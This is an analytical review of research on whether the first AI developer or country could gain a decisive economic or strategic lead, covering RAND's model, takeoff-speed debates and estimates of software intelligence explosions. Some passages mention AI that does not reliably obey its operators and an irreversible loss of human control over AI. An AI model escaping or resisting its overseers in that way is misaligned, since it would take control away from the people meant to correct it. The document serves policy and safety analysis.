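Copying a model is also easier than copying an economy that uses it well. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when a lead would shrink and when it would grow. In a newsletter post of the same title, he points out that China's DeepSeek narrowed the gap in models without closing the gaps in computing infrastructure or everyday use. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that richer countries generally use Anthropic's AI more, and that people in Singapore use it 4.6 times as much as the country's population would predict. But Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies, so its figures are of little use for comparing China with the United States.

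### RAND's model

Sytsma imagines two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single good using capital, human labour and AI labour. He tracks four gaps between them:

- **Technology (Δx):** how much more productive the leader's labour is, whether human or AI.
- **Deployment (Δz):** how much further the leader has added to its workforce with AI.
- **Hardware (Δh):** how much more infrastructure the leader has for running AI.
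- **Capital (Δκ):** how much more of all other productive capital the leader has per worker.

Each gap is a difference in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.5 means the leader has 1.65 times as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Hardware affects income by limiting how much AI a bloc can deploy.

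If the leader is ahead by 0.5 in both technology and deployment, and the blocs have equal capital, then Δy is 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.7, and the leader's income is about twice the follower's (e^0.7 ≈ 2.01). If investors then put more capital into the more productive bloc, the capital gap and Δy both rise towards 1, where the leader's income is 2.7 times the follower's. Sytsma runs the model with both instant and slow capital adjustment. When hardware is plentiful, slow adjustment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot stop it.

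He gives the leader a temporary head start and then lets it fade. After that, if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year like this:

- change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz
- change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

When λx is negative, the follower copies the leader's technology and the gap shrinks. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. When λx is positive, the leader's better AI helps it build better AI, and the gap grows. The number β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. Sytsma always makes λz negative, so a deployment gap on its own would fade.

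### Three ways a lead could grow

Self-improving AI is the most powerful route. Any positive λx makes the lead grow without limit, and because the gaps are logarithms, it grows extremely fast. With a λx of 0.25, the middle of the positive values Sytsma tries, a leader that starts with 1.65 times the follower's technology would have about 440 times as much after 10 years and about 10^32 times as much after 20, even without help from deployment. No real economy could do that, but Sytsma counts only whether a run passes a hundredfold income gap, so the impossible values don't directly affect his totals. He also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at a very large but finite size.

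A second route is learning from deployment. A bloc that uses more AI collects more data and experience, improves its models and finds more uses for them. The lead grows this way if βρ is greater than λxλz, even though both λs are negative. For example, if the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20% a year on their own, λxλz is 0.04, so a β and ρ of slightly more than 0.2 each are enough. This condition is easy to meet, but a bloc that deploys AI so widely tends to run out of hardware.

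The third route is reinvestment, which can turn that shortage into an advantage. The richer bloc spends some of its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it deploy more AI, learn more and get richer still. Sytsma considers extra investment ranging from 0.3% of national income a year, roughly the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, to 10%, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. If the gaps in technology and hardware would otherwise shrink by 20% a year, as before, and capital adjusts quickly, his condition for growth is met only when extra investment reaches about 3%, even with the strongest learning from deployment that he allows. If technology spread more slowly, less investment would be enough.

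### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and simulated 20 years in each run.

In about 21% of the runs, the blocs were converging toward equality. About 51% reached a hundredfold income gap, which would require the leader to grow roughly 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. In the other 28%, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 30% richer. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap was widening, though a leader that is 30% richer is hardly dominant.

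A longer head start widened the gap but hardly changed how many runs converged. With fast capital, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a 3-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one. At the top of Sytsma's range, a two-year head start would already give the leader about seven times the follower's technology and seven times its deployment. With fast capital and enough hardware, those advantages alone would produce a 55-fold income gap, before any of the three routes had an effect.

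So many runs diverged mostly because of the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-reinforcing AI progress from the start, and all of those runs diverged. They made up 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

Separating the two groups is more informative. Sytsma reports how many runs in each group passed the hundredfold mark, and the range of λx implies roughly how many runs each group contained.

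| Type of run | Approximate number of runs | Reached a hundredfold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing AI progress | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| No self-reinforcing progress | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

Someone who accepts the rest of the model but gives self-reinforcing progress a 10% chance should expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time. With a 50% chance, the figure is about 42%. Sytsma says that his results are not forecasts. But he writes in his newsletter that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", which is hard to reconcile with hundredfold gaps occurring about 5% of the time when AI progress does not reinforce itself.

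The top of the range for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from other researchers' estimates of how much automated research would speed up AI software. He guesses that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The result, about 0.5 a year, is a constant rate at which the lead grows. But the model multiplies it by the size of the lead, Δx, so a larger lead grows faster, and the two rates match only when Δx is exactly 1.

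Of the 82 runs that reached a hundredfold gap without self-reinforcing progress, 80 did so through reinvestment in hardware and 2 through learning from deployment. These 82 runs took a median of about 14.5 years to reach the gap, compared with about 10 years for runs with self-reinforcing progress, the fastest of which took about three.

### What the follower could do

Sytsma then tested two ways the follower might respond once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows the growth of its infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The next table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

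| Response at a fivefold gap | With self-reinforcing progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Sytsma concludes that no late response works well against self-improving AI, but the low success rates may just reflect how weak he made the responses. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx ranges from 0 to 0.5 in the self-reinforcing runs. Strong denial therefore removes self-reinforcement in about 12% of that range, which is close to its success rate of 11.5%. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better, but the simulation cannot show whether such a policy exists.

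The 92.8% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only about 80 runs. It is unclear how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose strong denial, since it would need to control something the leader could not make or buy elsewhere. American chip controls are the reverse case, in which the leading country restricts the one behind.

Sytsma mainly advises acting early, since a small gap is easier to close. In the self-reinforcing runs, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower applied it early enough. In the other runs, acting somewhat earlier made little difference to how well strong denial worked. A government that took the advice would also have to act before it knew whether the lead would last, and might start a damaging confrontation over a lead that would have shrunk anyway.

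### Bottlenecks

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that AI can perfectly replace human labour. Sytsma adds AI labour directly to human labour, with each unit of AI worth between 1 and 16 people. He reaches 16 by assuming that AI works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 and is up to four times as efficient as a person. If AI can perfectly replace people, a bloc that deploys enough of it never runs short of labour.

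Many economists expect bottlenecks to limit growth from AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" would hold back an explosion in growth. Production needs many different tasks, and if AI does most of them almost for free, the remaining ones limit output. They base their view on the history of the American economy. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute about half of its past growth to automation.

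Suppose every product requires all tasks in equal amounts, and AI does 90% of them instantly and at no cost. If all the workers move to the remaining 10%, output rises tenfold, then stops rising until AI can do more of the tasks, however good it gets at those it already does. For automation alone to give the leader a hundred times the income of a follower that had automated nothing, the leader would have to automate 99% of tasks. If the follower had already automated 90%, the leader would have to automate 99.9%.

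Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains will come late because most of the weak links have to be removed first. His paper with Tonetti is still preliminary, and its forecasts are far below Sytsma's. According to a critical blog post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), one forecast is that AI will raise output by 4% by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps visible after 2100. Even in their fastest scenario, growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040, according to another blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Its author expects at least 30%, believing that automation will happen sooner than the two economists are willing to consider.

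This is largely a disagreement about what AGI means. If AI can do every task, including running factories and repairing power lines, there are no human bottlenecks, but if it can do all office work and little physical work, there are many. Sytsma argues that a decisive advantage could still arise in a version of his model where AI is an imperfect substitute for people. But he also finds that an extra unit of AI adds less while people still do much of the work, which weakens the feedback in the years when a follower has its best chance of catching up.

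### Control, allies and mixed leads

Sytsma also assumes that AGI reliably does what its operators want. This assumption matters most in the runs with self-improving AI, where developers would have the least time to notice a fault. If the assumption is wrong, the leader could lose its lead by moving fast. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex technologies inevitably have accidents. It argues that countries well prepared for repeated AI accidents could do better than the winner of the initial sprint.

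The model has only two blocs, so the follower cannot find allies, buy chips from a neutral country or play one supplier off against another. In reality, other countries could also help the leader.

The same bloc also starts ahead or level in technology, deployment and hardware. The real contest is more mixed, since America leads in models and China installs more robots. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) describes a simulation in which the United States keeps a steady lead as long as AI is a tool for human workers. Once AI agents produce things by themselves, their number and ability matter more, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the United States. If so, the bloc that was initially behind could end up with the decisive advantage. Sytsma accepts something close to this in his newsletter, saying that China's skill at large-scale deployment and construction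 could give it an advantage without the best models.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes a different economic case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether one country could end up producing more than 99% of world output just by growing faster.

A country that grows exponentially at the same rate as everyone else keeps the same share of world output. But if AGI can do all work, a country can turn output into more AI and robots, which produce more output, so its growth rate may rise as its economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to output. Suppose one country is twice the size of another and initially grows at 2% a year, while the smaller one grows at 1%. The larger country is 3 times the size of the smaller one after 25 years, 11 times after 45 years, and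 51 times after 49 years. In the equation, the larger country's output becomes infinite in year 50. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks.

In this version the largest economy wins, whether or not it was first to AGI. But countries that trade freely grow together as a bloc, so a country or bloc needs more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter, so the rest of the world could outgrow it as a bloc.

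Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of it. Cutting off trade would be painful, since no country can make advanced chips by itself, but he thinks a bloc might accept a short-term loss if its economy were growing that fast.

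The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Factories, workers and raw materials are mostly outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad. For example, American AI could show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, which then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban profitable sales, which would make America poorer in the short term. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a group of allies extending today's chip controls.

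Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about this in the comments on a copy of the article *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. One expected a superintelligence to design products that people could not understand well enough to copy, or that would be out of date by the time they did. Another replied that other countries would have powerful AI too. They also discussed how much of the profits could go to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the leader in AI is only six months ahead, ASML may be able to demand a large share, because it can wait and make a deal with the second-placed company instead. If the leader can keep its rivals from building superintelligence for years, ASML loses that option.

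Davidson adds that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the earth, so the country would have far more resources than everyone else, even after the others had copied all its technology. It is unclear why a country with 60% of the world economy should get more than 60% of the solar system, but a country that had already reached 90% could keep its position this way.

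Davidson also considers whether a company alone could overtake the rest of the world in physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion of it. A company with $1 trillion of robots and factories could overtake that in nine months if they doubled every month, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. Davidson expects the doubling time to be closer to a year just after AGI. He thinks a company is unlikely to succeed, though he later raised his estimate of its chances because its AI might improve a great deal before rivals caught up.

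### Why income is not coercive power

Sam Winter-Levy, a participant in the podcast discussion of nuclear deterrence, objected that Davidson had ignored nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either country. America's income per person is roughly 70 times that of North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population. That is not far short of the gap Sytsma uses to mark extreme dominance. Like Fearon, Winter-Levy argues that a second-strike capability lets a poor country deter a much richer one. Davidson admitted that leaving this out was "an oversight".

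One reply in the same discussion was that such a rich country would also gain a large enough technological lead to remove its rivals' second-strike capability, or would move so much of its industry into space that a nuclear attack would hardly matter. This makes the economic argument depend on the military one, because the leader would still have to find its rivals' submarines and stop their missiles, though it would have more money to spend on both.

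Sytsma calculates that a leader with 100 times the follower's income could spend ten times the follower's annual income on hardware each year by investing a tenth of its own. This assumes the two blocs have similar populations, because his formula measures income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if American income per person were 100 times China's, total American output would be only about 25 times China's. A follower's income can also rise even as it falls far behind, in which case it can still afford its current nuclear weapons.

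Sytsma says that whether economic dominance would let a country coerce others depends on institutions, deterrence and political choices, none of which he models. A very rich country could offer better terms to allies, outbid its rival for scarce materials, and refuse to sell things the rival needed. Against a country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, these measures might be enough to get its way.

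Dangerous abilities could also arrive well before great wealth. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering would do little for growth until capable robots were available, but somebody could already use it to hack a rival's financial system.

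## Theories of a sudden or a gradual transition

A six-month lead gives a developer a large advantage if AI capability doubles every month, but little if it doubles every year. People who expect the first developer to dominate usually expect something like monthly doublings, while their opponents expect slower growth. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "gradual" has several meanings.

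### Three meanings of "gradual"

- AI improves without jumps, so each system is only slightly better than the one before it.
- AI improves slowly, so the takeoff lasts years or decades.
- AI affects the economy slowly, because firms, hospitals and armies take a long time to make use of it.

The transition to advanced AI could be gradual in one way and not in others. Capability could grow about 4,000-fold in a year without a single jump if it doubled every month. Laboratories could also reach superintelligence in months while most employers took 20 years to reorganise around it.

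Each meaning of a "sudden" transition also affects a race differently. Jumps in capability affect how much warning rivals get, the speed of growth affects how much a given lead is worth, and the speed of adoption affects how soon a lead in the laboratory turns into wealth or weapons.

### The case for a sudden transition

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it might not. Each better machine faces a harder problem, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. If the difficulty rises faster than the machine's ability, progress slows even though no person is involved.

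Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", examined the process in a 2008 essay of that name. Human researchers improve their tools, but their brains stay much the same, whereas an AI that rewrites itself also improves its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky argued that this process should either stall quickly or accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also argued from evolution that a modest change in design might bring an enormous gain in ability, since a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans alone have built cities and rockets.

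Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI system's speed of improvement equals the effort that goes into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Once the AI does most of this work itself, effort rises with its ability, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Bostrom thought a takeoff might last only hours or days, much faster than in most scenarios now debated.

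Many AI researchers take some version of a sudden transition seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that more than half of the participants in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The survey measures what AI researchers expect, but they are not experts on economic growth.

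### The case for a continuous transition

Paul Christiano set out the best-known opposing view in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very useful, so companies would spend heavily on it and collect the easy gains. By the time the incredibly capable AI arrived, the world would have changed a great deal, and one project would have less room to leap ahead.

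Christiano answered the point about chimpanzees by noting that evolution was not selecting them for skill with technology. When natural selection began to favour abilities that happened to help with technology, progress was fast because there had been no earlier selection for that skill. Engineers, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful all along, so they are less likely to leave such a large gain unexploited.

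Christiano's slow takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual rate of roughly 3%. He was ruling out a world that looks normal until superintelligence suddenly appears.

A gradual takeoff is not necessarily safe either. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term".

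Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for a much slower transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, not unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, getting people to adopt them, and making the changes to firms and laws that are needed before the products do much good. Different things slow each stage. A hospital cannot use a system that is usually right if its mistakes kill people, and much of the knowledge that a job requires is not written down. They expect the economic transformation to take decades.

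They also reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which AI leaves people behind. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change the world, which people have always gained by using tools. In their view, people with good AI tools would remain hard to overpower.

Christiano and these two authors all expect a gradual transition, but they disagree about a lot. Christiano expects an economy that doubles in four years and then in one, which is closer to Bostrom's picture than to the two authors' picture.

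The argument that slow adoption would make the transition gradual is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI research. An AI company can try a new training method on its own computers without approval from customers or regulators, so AI research could accelerate inside a few companies while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that AI also has to learn from the outside world. Self-driving cars, for instance, improved slowly because they needed years of experience on real roads. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could master every job from inside a data centre, but a model might still get much better at writing software there.

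### When better software speeds up research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce the disagreement to the value of one number. They imagine AI that can do every task in AI research. They hold the supply of chips constant, so progress must come from software, which they define to include algorithms, training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools. They do not assume any jumps in progress.

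In a simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

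If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes less time than the one before, and mathematically an infinite number of them fit into eight months.

Eth and Davidson express the difference with *r*, the number of times software capability doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Doubling capability increases the amount of thinking AI can do by as much as doubling the number of copies would.

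To double capability once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. Dividing by two gives the time:

length of each doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the previous one

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes more. Yudkowsky's claim that steady growth is unlikely amounts to saying that *r* is unlikely to be exactly 1.

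In the table, the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of how fast software was improving when they wrote. The last column compares the leader with a rival that follows the same path six months behind without copying anything from the leader. It shows how many times as capable as the rival the leader is when the leader completes its tenth doubling.

| r | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
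|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 148 months | 29 months | 1.15 times |
| 1 | 60 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 38 months | 2 months | 6 times |
| 1.4 | 29 months | 1 month | 19 times |
| 2.4 | 18 months | 5 days | 170 times |

In every row, the leader is twice as capable as the follower when the follower starts. The six-month lead then nearly disappears if *r* is 0.8 and becomes enormous if *r* is 2.4, so the value of being first depends heavily on *r*.

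The first doubling could be much shorter than six months. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would reach the millions within a few years. They guess that so many extra researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two. With a first doubling of one month, ten doublings would take about six months at an *r* of 1.2 and about two years at 0.8. A "fizzle" could still be alarming for a while, because at an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, capability would grow about 30-fold in the first year.

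Millions of automated researchers may not appear immediately. The first AI that matches human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the amount of thinking required to fall soon afterwards, as it has for earlier models.

### How large r might be

Nobody has observed AI doing all of AI research, so Eth and Davidson use the past work of human researchers to estimate *r*. They rely mainly on studies by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch compared how fast the number of researchers in a field grew with how fast the field's algorithms became more efficient.

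| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition because it is closest to modern AI. Estimates of *r* for image recognition range from 0.8 to 2.4, which spans every row of the first table. They also report a preliminary analysis by Epoch in which *r* was at least as high for language models.

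These numbers lean towards an explosion, but the data behind them are poor. A head count of researchers is a crude measure of research effort, since it ignores how good the researchers were and how many chips they had. If much of the progress came from the chips, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. Epoch's image-recognition study also measured how efficiently developers could train a model, while the argument depends partly on how efficiently they can run one. Eth and Davidson think their figures may instead be too low, because efficiency leaves out new abilities, which have mattered more than efficiency gains.

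Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, find the evidence for a high *r* suggestive but very uncertain. They want researchers to run experiments instead of further analyzing old data. For example, a laboratory could give some teams more staff and others more chips, and see which made more progress.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden) adds two factors that *r* leaves out. The first is that a million researchers working in parallel get less done than one researcher working a million times as long, because they duplicate work and some steps have to wait for others. The second is that software can only get so good on a given set of chips, so an explosion that starts close to that limit would end quickly.

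### What could slow it down

The most serious obstacle to a sudden transition is probably a shortage of computing power for experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Without extra chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

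Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that use little computing power. Work by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. If computing power stays at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further, to 1,000, leaves capability at 10,000.

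However, developers may have found so many improvements that suit large runs because they kept getting more chips and had no reason to look for improvements that suit small ones. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for those instead, though nobody knows what they would find. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

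In a race between countries, a shortage of computing power would slow everyone down but hurt the side with fewer chips the most. It would make a sudden takeoff less likely, but may make an existing lead last longer.

Training runs also take time. If each new generation of AI needs three months of training, thinking faster does not shorten the wait. A company whose training has become eight times as efficient could train an equally good model in 11 days, spend three months on a much better one, or choose something in between. It can also improve a model without retraining it, for instance by giving it better tools and instructions. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

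Ord (2026), a philosopher, considers this delay more important than most economists' models suggest. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time one trip round the feedback loop takes the "generation time". Progress can become infinite on a particular date only if the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero. If a generation always takes at least a month, there can be no more than 12 in a year. But each could bring a bigger improvement than the last, so growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord's result rules out literally infinite progress, which nobody should have expected, but still allows growth that would overwhelm governments.

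Ideas also get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. The number *r* already includes this effect, but it may not stay constant. If a piece of software uses its chips at 50% of their maximum speed, researchers can double that speed only once. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be best at improvements that a computer can check automatically, and such improvements may run out first. Progress would then come in a "growth spurt" that ends when it depends on something AI is bad at. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader version of this objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do.

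Physical testing is a smaller obstacle for software than for anything else. A new training method can be tested on a computer alone, while a drug needs patients and a missile needs a test range. Simulations could replace some physical tests, and a rich developer could run many others at the same time. Even so, the leading developer's software could improve rapidly for a year before new hardware made any difference.

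### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether AI progress is already in a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time.

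They multiply three quantities:

1. the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, which is assumed to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research productivity rises with one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The third is estimated at about 6.5 from Epoch's data. The condition holds if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15.

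The estimate of the actual figure uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. The company's best models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The product of the three quantities is therefore a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration would need.

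This calculation is broadly consistent with Eth and Davidson's model, in which *r* is essentially the return to research. Once AI does all the research, doubling its capability doubles the research workforce, so the other two quantities multiply to 1 and the strength of the loop depends only on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop while people still do much of the work. Their result doesn't show that the loop would stay weak after full automation, and they think it is getting stronger.

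The answer also depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues mention one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their figure of 9% per point. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated. A twofold gain, at the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers, would mean only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. At most, one can say that a self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by September 2026, and better data from AI companies could change that conclusion.

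They also distinguish narrow from broad acceleration, which matters for national power. AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at running a factory or planning a war. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably cover mathematics and software, including much of hacking, but could leave the leader with ordinary abilities in other areas.

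### The September 2026 warning

Two weeks after that paper, Alan Chan published a warning about intelligence explosions with a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes years of progress compressed into months or less. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions of people.

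The paper argues that an intelligence explosion could turn "modest" leads into decisive ones. It warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could start an international conflict, and that actually gaining one could destroy checks and balances within and between countries. It recommends that governments place auditors inside AI companies, consider a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and prepare international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind.

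According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, they acknowledge that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is compatible with this view, because a loop that is too weak to cause an explosion today can become strong enough in a few years.

The list of authors is impressive, and Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't. They also work for companies that benefit if investors believe their products are about to become much more powerful. However, they are asking for closer supervision of those companies, which makes the warning less likely to be a sales pitch. It strengthens the case for a decisive advantage mainly by showing that people close to the research consider it plausible. Much of the field does not share their confidence. Participants in a July 2025 workshop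 held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed both the prospect of rapid acceleration and the view that AI is just another software tool for researchers.

### Sudden does not mean decisive

In a 2019 essay on how a slow takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage, Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's comparison of the transition to an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times as fast. If a lead of about 30 years would have been decisive in the original, a lead of four months to three years would be decisive in the faster version. He thought it at least 30% likely that some project would have the chance to take such an advantage, whether or not it did so.

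A three-year lead would be very large even without any acceleration. If capability doubled steadily every six months, the leader would be 64 times as capable as its rival, the same ratio as a six-month lead with monthly doublings. For a four-month lead to be worth as much, capability would have to double about every 20 days. The shorter leads in Kokotajlo's range therefore depend on a takeoff that could be gradual in the sense of having no jumps, but that few people would call slow.

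Christiano's objection that technology spreads still applies, and Kokotajlo himself later wrote that one of the key arguments in his essay was seriously flawed. He argued that a project would need a shorter lead, but he did not show that the leads projects actually get would not shorten too. If AI helps the leader invent things ten times as fast, it may also help followers copy them ten times as fast. A file containing the leading model is much easier to take across a border than a steelworks and its trained staff, so some of the critics whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

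His main point holds despite these objections, because whether a lead is decisive depends on its length as well as the speed of progress. A slow takeoff makes a decisive advantage harder to get, since the leader has to stay ahead for years, but secrecy, export controls or a much larger supply of chips might make that possible.

A sudden takeoff can also fail to produce a decisive advantage. If two developers are a week apart when capability is doubling every month, the leader is only about 17% ahead. If the acceleration covers only software and mathematics, the leader may be unable to find its rival's submarines. And if software capability has a limit, a follower six months behind will reach that limit six months after the leader, unless the leader has used the time to disable the follower or to gain something the follower cannot match, such as control over the supply of chips.

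## What measurements show about speed and about leads

For the first developer to gain a decisive lead, AI has to speed up its own development and rivals have to fail to catch up. Researchers have better data on speed than on leads. Some of the best data come from inside AI companies, which choose what to publish. Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, do much of the independent measurement.

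### Is AI improving faster?

The main measures of speed disagree:

| Measure | Pattern | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Faster growth since 2024, but unreliable for the best models | METR's own tests |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A steady 14 to 15 points a year since 2024 | Scores on many tests |
| Anthropic's version of that index | Acceleration since October 2025 | Anthropic, with METR's analysis |
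| Success on OpenAI's research tasks | Rapid improvement, over too short a period to show acceleration | OpenAI alone |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Little change from 2023 to late 2025, then rapid improvement | OpenAI alone |
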